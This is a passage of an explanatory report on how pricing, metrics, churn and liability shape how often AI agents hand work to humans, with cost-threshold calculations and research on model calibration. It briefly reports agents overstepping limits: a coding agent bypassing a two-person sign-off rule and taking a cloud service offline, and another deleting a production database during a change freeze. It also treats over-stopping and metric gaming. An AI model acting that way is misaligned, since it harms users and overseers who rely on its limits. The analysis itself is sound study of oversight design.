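# How commercial incentives make AI agents stop for a human too rarely or too often

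## What it means for an agent to stop, and who pays when it does

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that chooses its own steps in doing a task. It looks things up, runs commands, sends messages, reads the results and tries again. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle paperwork. Every agent eventually reaches a case it may get wrong, and it can then continue alone or bring in a person. How often it should bring in a person depends on the cost of mistakes and of people's time, but in practice the frequency also depends on how the company selling the agent charges for it, which numbers the company reports, whether its customers stay, and who has to pay for damage.

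Suppose a customer contacts a retailer's AI support agent to return a coffee machine. The shop accepts returns for thirty days after delivery. It is day 33, but the customer explains that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour, who forgot about it for a week. The courier's record doesn't settle the matter, and the agent isn't sure whether the shop owes a refund. It can answer yes or no anyway, or hand the conversation to a member of staff. *Managing Escalations*, a help page from the vendor Applied Labs, lists refunds among the common reasons to bring in a human.

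### What counts as a stop

A *stop* is the point at which an agent no longer acts alone and instead asks a question, seeks approval, gives a warning, or hands the case to a person. In the coffee machine case, the agent could ask the customer for a message from the neighbour that shows the date. It could prepare the refund and wait for a supervisor to approve it. If it is only assisting a member of staff who is dealing with the customer, it could warn that person that the return looks late and leave the choice to them. Or it could hand the whole conversation to a person, which is called an *escalation* or handoff.

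Doubt about the right answer is only one reason for an agent to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends approval before any irreversible action, such as a purchase or a file deletion, however confident the agent is. Decagon's *AI escalation policy*, a glossary entry from a company that sells customer-service agents, lists signs of anger or distress, a direct request for a human, and conversations that keep repeating without progress as reasons to bring in a person. It also calls for legal disputes and fraud claims to always go to a person.

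A stop doesn't always halt the work. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model, when working as a coding agent, can ask a question and meanwhile continue with whatever doesn't depend on the reply. Continuing is also a choice, even when nobody notices it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that each time an agent sends a reply or commits a change, it has implicitly decided against asking for guidance.

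The *stopping rate* is the share of cases in which the agent stops. It is of little use unless "case" is defined. If a case is a whole task, a coding agent that asks permission twenty times during one task has the same stopping rate as an agent that asks once. If a case is a single action, their rates are very different. Product design can also change the rate. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a Plan Mode in which the user approves the whole plan at the start. Without it, the agent might ask about each step.

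### Too rarely and too often

An agent is *under-stopping* if it stops less often than would minimise the total harm, including lost time and money, to everyone affected, such as the customer and the shop. It is *over-stopping* if it stops more often than that. A single bad refund doesn't prove under-stopping, since an agent that stopped often enough to prevent every error would probably waste a great deal of human time. Similarly, a single needless handoff doesn't prove over-stopping.

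People who build agents recognise that they can stop too often or too rarely. The vendor of Fin, a widely sold customer-service agent, warns in *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* that under a tight policy the agent hands off work it could easily do, while under a loose one it keeps talking to someone vulnerable or already angry. In the coding literature, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses "over-persistence" for an agent that keeps trying after it has enough evidence that it cannot get past an obstacle, and "premature handoff" for one that gives up before it has gathered that evidence or while it could still fix the problem.

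An agent can also stop at the right rate but on the wrong cases. If it hands over the simple returns and decides the doubtful ones alone, the total may look fine on a dashboard. The right rate changes over time. When prices were changing often, Fin's own support team didn't trust the agent to answer billing questions accurately, so the team sent them all to staff, improved the agent's reference material, and later let the agent answer them again.

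### The three parties, and what the refund costs each of them

The *vendor* is the company that sells the agent. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, here the retailer. The *user* is the person the agent deals with, here the customer with the coffee machine. The EU's AI Act divides the roles in nearly the same way. *Article 3*, the definitions page of the European Commission's guide to the Act, uses "provider" for the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a firm builds a support agent for its own shop. A vendor may also have a supplier, because many agents run on a model that another company trained.

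If the agent wrongly grants the refund, the shop loses the price of a coffee machine. If it wrongly refuses, the customer is out of pocket, and the shop may lose that customer's future orders without ever learning why. Both are examples of *error cost*, the loss to whoever bears it when the agent acts and is wrong. The vendor bears neither loss directly and may even collect a fee for the wrongful refusal. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* describes a hypothetical furniture retailer that pays its vendor for each resolved issue. The vendor counts a long enough silence as a resolution if an automated check agrees, so it could be paid when a shopper gives up in disgust.

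Handing over to a person has a different cost. The *review cost* is the human time that one stop takes and the delay it causes. The shop pays a member of staff to read the conversation and decide, and the customer waits, perhaps until morning. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person overseeing several agents, and separates the cost of interrupting that person from the time spent answering and from the delay to the task. The paper adds that every question competes for the same person's attention, so one that the agent could have settled from its own records may hold up another that only a human can answer.

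The handoff takes none of the vendor's staff time, but a vendor that charges per resolution loses its fee. The lost fee is not part of the review cost, because the shop keeps the money and no resources are used up. It still counts as a cost in the vendor's accounts, so the vendor's interest differs from the shop's.

Sometimes people outside all three roles bear the loss. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must sign off production changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost access to the service had never dealt with the agent and had no chance to stop it.

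### Who sets the stopping rate

Much of what determines when an agent stops is set before the deployer configures it, starting in training. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how the company puts its Claude models in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI says it designed GPT-6 Astra to be a better collaborator, which makes the model more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result. OpenAI also warns that the model may therefore stop where a user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

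Default settings matter because many people never change them. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". The same announcement introduced a mode in which Claude makes the permission decisions itself while safeguards monitor actions before they run. Anthropic later made this mode the default on several plans, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports, so a developer on one of those plans who leaves the settings alone now approves fewer actions than before. In customer service, Fin hands over to a person without any set-up when a customer clearly asks for one, shows strong frustration or gets stuck repeating the same thing. Charles, another vendor of customer service agents, introduced its escalation triggers with all of them switched off to avoid disrupting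 its customers' existing arrangements.

The deployer can then adjust part of this, though how much depends on what the vendor has built. Fin's rules can prevent an escalation as well as cause one. The rules in Klaviyo's *How to configure escalation rules* can only add handoffs, so a shop that wants fewer has to edit the agent's skills or give it better content. Deployers can also use written instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for an older model, includes a sample instruction to make progress rather than ask for clarification unless the missing information would change the answer or create a meaningful risk. Wang, Liu and Wang mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its agents' escalation thresholds when human staff are scarce.

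Wang, Zhu and colleagues rightly note that the same model can leave people with more or less control depending on how the deployer configures it, so they place the decisive choice at deployment. But the vendor sets the product's options, default settings and underlying behavior, and a business with no engineers of its own will mostly accept them.

### Four commercial pressures

Under *outcome-based pricing*, the vendor charges only when the agent delivers a defined result, such as a resolved conversation. This usually pushes towards fewer stops. Intercom, the company behind Fin, says in Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* (2026) that it chose not to charge when a conversation had to go to a human, and that it came to measure every failure in lost revenue. The vendor may earn nothing even when the agent has done useful work. An analyst in TechTarget's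 *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* gives the example of an agent that earns no fee for verifying the customer and finding the order, though this leaves a human colleague with a much shorter job. A vendor that also sells a software licence for each human support worker has the opposite incentive, because the buyer needs fewer licences if the agent seldom hands over. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* makes this argument against older rivals, and although it is a sales pitch, the conflict of interest it describes is real.

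**Completion metrics.** A *completion rate* is the share of cases recorded as finished without a person. Vendors advertise it and managers set targets for it. A handoff normally lowers the rate, so it too encourages fewer stops. But it can encourage more stops when early handoffs are left out of the total. An agent that hands off every awkward conversation in its first message will then score very well, because only the conversations it kept are counted.

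**Churn** is the loss of customers who cancel, stop using a product or switch to another. The risk of churn tends to discourage stops, because a user notices each interruption at once, whereas a mistake may surface weeks later or never. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers switched off Claude Code's permission checks altogether. A serious enough error can have the opposite effect. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and a customer with that experience may well want an agent that asks first. In the refund case, the shop can lose the shopper, but the vendor risks losing the shop only if the shop notices and blames the agent.

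**Liability.** A company that may have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to make it stop more, since a warning or an approval gives the company something to point to afterwards. It may want stops that protect it whether or not they protect anyone else. The reverse happens where the stop itself does harm. A self-driving car that halts in a traffic lane is an example, and the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) count vehicle immobilisations among the safety events that companies must report. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

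### Why look at customer service, self-driving tests and clinical alerts

Direct evidence on how these pressures change an agent's behaviour is scarce, partly because vendors hold most of the data. But three fields have kept records of machines and people handing work to each other, each under different conditions. In customer service, a handoff affects the bill. In self-driving tests, companies must publish records of their stops. With clinical alerts, sending a warning takes almost no effort. None of these fields is a perfect stand-in for AI agents in general.

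| | Who stops | Who counts the stops | Who pays for a stop | Who pays for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | The agent, or a user who asks for a person | Usually the vendor's software | The deployer in wages, the user in waiting, and often the vendor in lost fees | The user and the deployer |
| Self-driving test | The safety driver | The testing company, which reports to the regulator | The testing company | The testing company and other road users |
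| Clinical alert | Software that warns a clinician | The hospital's record system | The clinician in time, the hospital in wages | The patient first, then perhaps the clinician and the hospital |

Customer service is the closest match because it already uses AI agents. Unlike in coding, the user and the reviewer are different people. A programmer who gets a question from a coding agent wants the work done, is the one interrupted, and can judge whether the question was worth asking. The customer with the coffee machine sees only the wait, and the shop's employee sees only the conversations that the agent passed on. The count of solved problems is also less independent than it looks because, as TechTarget notes, the company that sends the invoice chooses the proxy for what counts as solved.

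In self-driving tests, a *disengagement* is a switch from automated to human driving because of a failure or a safety concern. In the tests that California regulates, a safety driver watches the road the whole time and takes control when this happens. An AI agent working alone has no such observer and must detect its own doubt, which is harder. The company also pays the driver whether or not they take over, so one more disengagement adds little labour cost, though it adds to a published count. The California DMV says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies, and that companies don't have to file them for vehicles operating under deployment permits.

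A clinical alert is a warning that appears while a doctor, nurse or pharmacist is at work, for instance when a new prescription may interact badly with a drug the patient already takes. The clinician stays in charge throughout, so the system isn't handing over a case, and many of these systems apply fixed rules without estimating their own chance of being wrong. The comparison with AI agents is still useful because the company that supplies the warnings loses no time when clinicians read them, and it may fear blame for leaving one out. Clinicians have limited attention for these warnings and can develop *alert fatigue*, the tendency to give warnings less attention when there are many of them. A coding agent's approval prompts make similar demands on its user's attention, except that the agent may be unable to continue until somebody clicks.

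## Working out how often an agent should stop

Whether the agent in the coffee machine case should decide alone or hand over depends on how likely it is to be right and how much a mistake would cost compared with a review. With a few simplifying assumptions, anyone who can estimate those numbers can calculate when the agent should stop.

### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent is right. If it acts, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × error cost on average. Stopping costs the review cost every time. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

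(1 − p) × error cost > review cost,

which is the same as

p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost).

The right-hand side of the second line is the *stopping threshold*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that it is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. If the threshold is lower, the agent acts in some cases where the likely damage exceeds the cost of a review, and if it is higher, the agent stops for some reviews that cost more than the damage they prevent.

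Suppose a review costs $8 and an average mistake costs $40, counting the losses of everyone affected. The threshold is then 1 − 8/40, or 0.80. Now suppose the shop's agent gets 1,000 conversations, which fall into three groups.

| Conversations | p | Average cost of acting | Cost of stopping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | $2 | $8 | Act |
| 250 | 0.75 | $10 | $8 | Stop |
| 150 | 0.40 | $24 | $8 | Stop |

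An agent that follows the rule acts on the 600 easy conversations, which costs $1,200 in damage from wrong answers, and stops on the other 400, which costs $3,200 in reviews. It stops 40% of the time and costs $4,400 in total, compared with $7,300 for an agent that never stops and $8,000 for one that always stops. It still gives about 30 wrong answers in the easy conversations, but reviewing all 600 to catch them would cost $4,800 and prevent $1,200 of damage.

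A vendor bears only some of these costs, so it will usually prefer a different threshold.

### Correcting the simple rule

The rule assumes that the person who takes over is always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) drops that assumption by adding the expected cost of that person's mistakes to the cost of stopping. If the shop's staff get 90% of these cases right, each stop costs $8 plus a 10% chance of losing $40, or $12 on average. The threshold falls to 0.70, so the agent should settle the middle group alone, and the best stopping rate drops from 40% to 15%. A shop that kept the old threshold would pay $6,000 instead of $5,500.

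Yu and colleagues also show that handoffs reduce errors only if the reviewer is more accurate than the agent would have been on the same cases. In their test, software predicted whether a river would be too warm for salmon, and reviewers had to be right about 93% of the time before handing over the doubtful days improved accuracy. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a review's priority should depend partly on whether a person can change the outcome. If the shop's employee sees the same courier record as the agent and can't find out anything more, the handoff costs $8 and leaves the refund as doubtful as before.

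One kind of mistake can also be worse than another. In the river test, a missed warm day counted as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three, so the software needed 99% confidence to declare a day safe but only 67% to declare it dangerous. Similarly, if wrongly refusing a refund costs $80 and wrongly paying one costs $20, the agent needs 90% confidence to refuse without asking and 60% to pay. At 75% confidence, it should pay without asking if refunding looks right, but hand over to a human if refusing does.

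Finally, the rule treats a correct action as free. If acting uses $2 of computing that a stop would save, the $2 comes off the review cost and the threshold rises to 0.85. Computing the agent used before stopping doesn't change the threshold, because the shop pays for it either way.

### Getting a usable estimate of p

A shop can at least look up or argue about the costs. The probability usually comes from the model or from software that monitors it, and may be badly wrong.

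An agent's estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of being right turn out right. If the estimates run 10 points too high, an agent set to stop below 0.80 stops only when its true chance of being right is below 0.70. In the example, it would settle the middle group on its own, and the total cost would rise to $4,900. Underconfidence can cost more. If the estimates run 16 points too low, even the easy conversations come out at 0.79, so the agent stops on every conversation and the total cost is $8,000.

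Besides being calibrated, the agent's estimates have to separate likely successes from likely failures. The agent would be right in 81.75% of the 1,000 conversations. If it gave 0.8175 as its estimate for every conversation, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the estimate would never fall below the threshold and the agent would cost $7,300.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found this problem in a small open model that scored its own answers, nearly all of them to reading-comprehension questions. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was only 7 percentage points, but its scores took eight distinct values across 10,705 answers and separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations had a gap of 22 points, yet it separated right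 from wrong far better and could safely let more answers through at high accuracy targets. A company can rescale scores to correct a consistent gap, but this doesn't improve how well they rank the answers.

Larger and newer models are often overconfident too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models overestimated their accuracy by 16 and 18 points when they checked text for made-up content. For the more specialised models in that test, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%. A calibration figure from a vendor's benchmark may therefore not hold for a shop's own customers.

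Overconfident estimates can still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its probabilities were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to settle. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

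A deployer can check calibration without access to the model's internals. Staff grade a random sample of conversations, including ones the agent settled alone. They then group the conversations by the agent's stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share it got right. The sample should be largest near the threshold for stopping, because a small bias there changes whether the agent should stop.

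### The thresholds that models already have

A model has some tendency to act or stop even if nobody gives it a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this tendency in eight models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the Qwen3.5 (Alibaba), GPT-5 (OpenAI), Llama (Meta) and Mistral families. None of them is a current frontier model. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The datasets for all four tasks include the decisions people actually made. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used a fifth dataset, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a side check.

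In each trial the model made a prediction using a hint about its likely accuracy, such as the fact that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line. They took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

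GPT-5-mini had the lowest threshold, at 53%. The small Qwen model was at 56%, the large one at 81%, Mistral Small at 85%, GPT-5-nano at 91% and Llama 4 Maverick at 92%. The thresholds for Llama 3.3 and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100%, which is impossible as a probability but means that the fitted line was still above 50% escalation at perfect accuracy. The thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5-mini was much readier to act than the smaller GPT-5-nano, but the large Qwen model was less ready to act than the small one.

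The baseline test mentioned no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. For a shop where a review costs $8 and a mistake costs $40, the large Qwen model's 81% threshold would be nearly ideal. GPT-5-mini would tend to decide the middle group without asking a human. A company that switched from one of these models to another could greatly change how often its agent stops, even if it kept every setting the same.

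The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. If a model escalated as often as it had with a hint of 90% accuracy, they put its confidence at 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations (66%). The measure is indirect, because anything else that makes a model escalate less also raises its inferred confidence. Averages were misleading. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition.

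To see whether the behaviour could change, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, so they should escalate when their chance of being right is below 75%. They also let the models reason for longer before choosing. The figures show how often each model made the lower-cost choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
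| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked best. The small Qwen model learned to write out the expected cost before deciding, and it then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which it hadn't trained on. But it still relied on the hint for the accuracy. Without the hint, the model had no reliable estimate of p and made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

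### What newer models do

More recent tests suggest that newer models haven't solved this. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled several facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks, so that an agent had to notice the gaps and ask about them. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%, and its questions covered fewer than a quarter of the gaps. These drops are larger than one would expect in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent could hardly ever pass by guessing. They also found that training a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions improved both its questions and its results.

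*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 156 short scenarios involving tasks such as handling files, sending messages and making purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the cases where most human judges would have stopped, and held back in 19% of the cases where they would have acted. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 40% and 21%. The judges were three computer science students who often disagreed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Every model also asked the user less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. This drop is more worrying, and measuring it doesn't depend on the judges. It suggests that a model's answers to a questionnaire are poor evidence of how often it will ask the user while carrying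 out a task.

Some models also failed to account for how serious a mistake would be. Under the threshold rule, an agent should stop more often when a mistake would be more serious. But in matched scenarios meant to differ only in the stakes, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never changed how often it acted, even though it agreed with the judges more than any other model overall.

Telling a model the threshold doesn't seem to work well either. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models of the time with a stated penalty for wrong answers and the option to abstain. They almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that offering small open models the exact words "I abstain" in the prompt raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference.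 Moon also describes an earlier test in which four frontier models did abstain more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

By contrast, when Pochampally gave three models an explicit written policy that settled each case, they followed it between 97% and 100% of the time. An agent can follow a policy such as "ask before any refund after day 30" by reading a date, but to follow "ask if you are less than 80% sure" it has to estimate its own reliability. A deployer that wants a numerical threshold can have separate software apply it to a confidence score that the deployer has checked against real outcomes. Those outcomes need to come from similar cases. When Moon calibrated such a score on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the score did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the simple invitation to abstain.

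### When several agents share one person

The cost of a review stays at $8 only if the shop can always find another reviewer at the same price. Suppose the 1,000 conversations arrive every day, and the shop has eight employees who can each review 50 a day. The 400 stops would take up all their time, and the queue would keep growing because conversations don't arrive evenly.

Each extra stop then delays everyone behind it. If the delay adds $3 to the cost of a stop, the threshold falls to 0.725 and the agent should settle the middle group alone. That clears the queue, and without the delay the middle group is worth reviewing again. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, show mathematically that the best policy changes with the queue, passing on only the riskier cases when the backlog is long. The policy also passes on more cases when the agent has become less reliable, for instance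 because the cases have changed since its training. If the backlog is long enough and the agent unreliable enough, no threshold helps, and the organisation has to add staff or take fewer cases.

A long queue can make a handoff pointless. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, requires the system to refuse an action by default if nobody can review it while it is still reversible.

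When time is short, the shop should review the cases where a review saves the most. Reviewing one of the 150 most doubtful conversations saves $16 on average, while reviewing one of the 250 in the middle saves only $2. Reviewing just the first 150 brings the total down from $7,300 to $4,900, and reviewing the other 250 saves a further $500.

The threshold rule also leaves out the choice between searching for an answer and asking for it, which Wang and colleagues include in their model of agents sharing one person. Each agent lacks a fact that it may find in old records, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. While an agent waits, it can work on other parts of the task, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

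When a single agent has nothing left to do except find the missing fact, every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. The best policy has one threshold for asking a person and another for stopping the search after asking, both counted in failed searches. In one worked case, an agent waiting for an answer should stop searching after five failures. When it should ask depends on how much of a burden the interruption is to the person. If the burden of answering is 1 unit and that of the interruption is 1.5, the agent should ask at once. If the interruption's burden is 8, it should search three times first, and if it is 60, six times. The threshold for asking can therefore be lower or higher than the threshold for stopping.

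An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it gets on with that work. Being able to withdraw a question can also justify asking sooner. In one example, this option raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but slightly lowers the total cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention.

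When several agents share a manager, the order in which the manager should answer their questions depends on which other questions are waiting. Suppose purchase A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that its missing fact is in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and the chance is 10%. If these are the only two, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a purchase C, which isn't urgent but can't proceed without the manager, the manager should answer B first while A's agent searches the records. That agent will probably find the fact, which leaves the manager free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score calculated separately for each task can give the right order in both situations.

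Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules: always ask, ask in random order, and search once before asking. Most of that saving comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking for each task. Compared with a policy that did this but ignored the competition for the person's time, the saving was only 1.1%, though it rose to 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks.

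A small trial with real AI agents fitted the same pattern. When searching was expensive, coordination made no difference if the person was always available and saved about 11% if the person's time was scarce, with wide variation between runs. The agents in the model never act on a guess, and every answer they get is correct, so the study can help a shop manage questions but not decide how many mistakes to accept.

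### Why no single stopping rate is a benchmark

How often the agent should stop in the same 1,000 conversations can vary widely, depending on the cost of a review relative to the cost of a mistake. For a content-moderation system, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) set the cost of a review, based on reviewers' time and pay, at about 0.64 of the cost of a mistake. With that ratio, the threshold is 0.36, and all the shop's conversations are above it, so the agent should never stop. If a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, as a missed warm day did in the river test, the threshold is 0.99 and the agent should always stop.

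The mix of cases matters just as much. If a review costs $8 and a mistake costs $40, an agent should stop in 10% of conversations at a shop where 900 in 1,000 are easy and 100 are very doubtful. At the original shop, it should stop in 40%, or in 15% if the reviewers are overloaded or wrong one time in ten. A buyer who compared the two shops' agents by their stopping rates could easily mistake a difference between the shops' customers for a difference in the agents' quality.

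An agent that stops at the right rate but on the wrong cases can cost more than one that never stops or always stops. If the original shop's agent hands over 400 easy conversations and settles every doubtful one alone, it stops at the right rate, 40%, but the total cost is $9,700.

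## Working out how often the vendor wants it to stop

The threshold of 0.80 in the coffee machine example takes in everyone's costs, few of which appear in the vendor's accounts. To find out how often the vendor would like its agent to stop, a buyer can repeat the calculation with the vendor's money. It needs four amounts:

- f is the fee the vendor collects for each conversation that counts as resolved.
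- q is the chance that a wrong answer still counts as a resolution, for example because the customer gives up and leaves.
- k is the vendor's average loss from a wrong answer, through liability, refunds and customers who cancel.
- h is the vendor's net gain from a stop. It is positive if the vendor charges for handoffs, and negative if stops annoy the shop enough to put the renewal at risk.

Assume that every right answer counts as a resolution. If the agent acts, it is right with probability p and the vendor earns f. Otherwise it is wrong, and the vendor earns fq on average and loses k. Acting is therefore worth

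pf + (1 − p)(fq − k)

to the vendor, and stopping is worth h. The two are equal when p is

(h + k − fq) ÷ (f(1 − q) + k).

This is the *vendor's threshold*, the stopping threshold that earns the vendor most. The formula is a simple illustration and doesn't come from a published model. It is easier to compare with the earlier rule when written as

1 − (f − h) ÷ (f(1 − q) + k).

This rule has the same form as the earlier one, 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost). It replaces the review cost with f − h, the income the vendor gives up when the agent stops on a case it would have got right. It replaces the error cost with f(1 − q) + k, the vendor's loss when the agent is wrong instead of right. The vendor's threshold is the best one for everybody if these two amounts are in the same ratio as the real review cost and error cost, which is one to five in the example, even if the amounts themselves are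 much smaller.

### Three ways to pay for the same agent

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) gives Fin's price as $0.99 per resolution, so let f be $0.99. Let q be 0.5, which means the vendor collects its fee for half of the wrong answers. The values of q, and of k and h below, are hypothetical. The shop still has 1,000 conversations, a review still costs $8 and a mistake still costs $40.

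| How the shop pays | k | h | Threshold | Conversations handed over | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99 per resolution | $0.10 | $0 | Below 0 | 0 | $7,300 |
| $0.99 per resolution | $2 | $0 | 0.60 | 150 | $4,900 |
| Flat fee | $2 | $0 | 1 | 1,000 | $8,000 |
| $0.99 per resolution or handoff | $2 | $0.99 | 1 | 1,000 | $8,000 |
| *Lowest total cost, for comparison* | | | 0.80 | 400 | $4,400 |

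When a wrong answer costs the vendor only 10 cents, it profits even from wrong answers, because each brings in about 50 cents in fees on average. A stop brings in nothing, so the vendor does better if the agent acts, however doubtful the case, which is what a threshold below zero means. Even the 150 most doubtful conversations, in which the agent will probably be wrong, earn the vendor about 63 cents each. Over all 1,000 conversations, the vendor makes about $305 more than it would with a threshold of 0.80, and everyone affected pays $2,900 more in total.

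If the vendor loses $2 per wrong answer, it loses about 51 cents on average by acting on one of the most doubtful conversations, so it now prefers to hand those over. It still earns about 37 cents by acting on each conversation in the middle group, where a review would be slightly better overall. The total comes to $4,900, only $500 above the minimum, although the vendor bears just a twentieth of the damage from a mistake. To bring the threshold to exactly 0.80, k would have to be about $4.46.

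The vendor's behaviour changes in jumps. As k rises from about $1.16 to $3.46, the agent keeps handing over the same 150 conversations. Slightly above $3.46, it hands over another 250. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) finds a similar jump in a model where an agent chooses which language model to use for a job. As the agent's share of the result rises, its best choice stays the same up to a certain point, then switches to a different language model. A buyer who raises a penalty a little and sees no effect may therefore be wrong to conclude that penalties don't work. Real conversations don't fall into three neat groups, so a real agent's stopping rate would probably change more smoothly.

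Under a flat fee, the vendor earns the same amount whatever the agent does. Acting can't earn it more and may cost it $2, so it prefers a stop unless the agent is certain. Paying the same fee for a handoff as for a resolution has the same result, because a stop then earns $0.99 for sure and acting earns $0.99 at best. This holds for any k above zero and any q. A smaller payment for handoffs can still make sense. With k at $2, paying about 50 cents would raise the threshold for acting from 0.60 to 0.80.

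If the vendor handed over every conversation, the shop would cancel. That risk makes h negative in the formula. With a flat fee the threshold becomes 1 + h/k, so if each stop costs the vendor 40 cents in lost renewals, the threshold falls to 0.80. If each stop costs it $2 or more, the agent never stops. The stopping rate under a flat fee therefore depends on whether the vendor loses more business through handoffs or through mistakes, so a flat fee doesn't reliably lead to over-stopping.

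Some contracts charge a partly flat fee. According to *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, Fin's price includes a minimum of 50 resolutions a month. A shop that stays below the minimum pays nothing extra for another resolution, so the vendor's income from that shop doesn't depend on whether the agent stops.

### Better counting isn't enough

A buyer's natural response to the first case is to refuse to pay for wrong answers. Suppose an audit catches all of them, so that q falls to zero. With k at 10 cents, the threshold rises only to 0.09, and the agent still never stops. Neither a wrong answer nor a stop now earns a fee, but if the agent acts, it may turn out to be right. The vendor needs to lose something from a mistake, or gain something from a stop, before it has much reason to make the agent stop.

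The vendor may also be able to influence q. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* lists "gaming pressure on the detection rule" among the risks of outcome-based pricing, along with definitions that drift and disputes over who achieved the result. If the vendor decides how many hours of silence count as a resolution, it can raise q without changing the agent's answers.

The formula predicts the direction of a vendor's financial incentive, but it is a poor forecast of what the vendor will do. It assumes that the vendor knows p, sets the threshold alone and cares only about its income from each conversation. A vendor may accept lower income now to build a reputation, or may not have done this calculation. The vendor may also save on computing when the agent stops early, and that saving belongs in h. In the first case, the saving would have to exceed 63 cents a conversation for the vendor to prefer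 handing over the most doubtful ones.

### What earlier research on gatekeepers found

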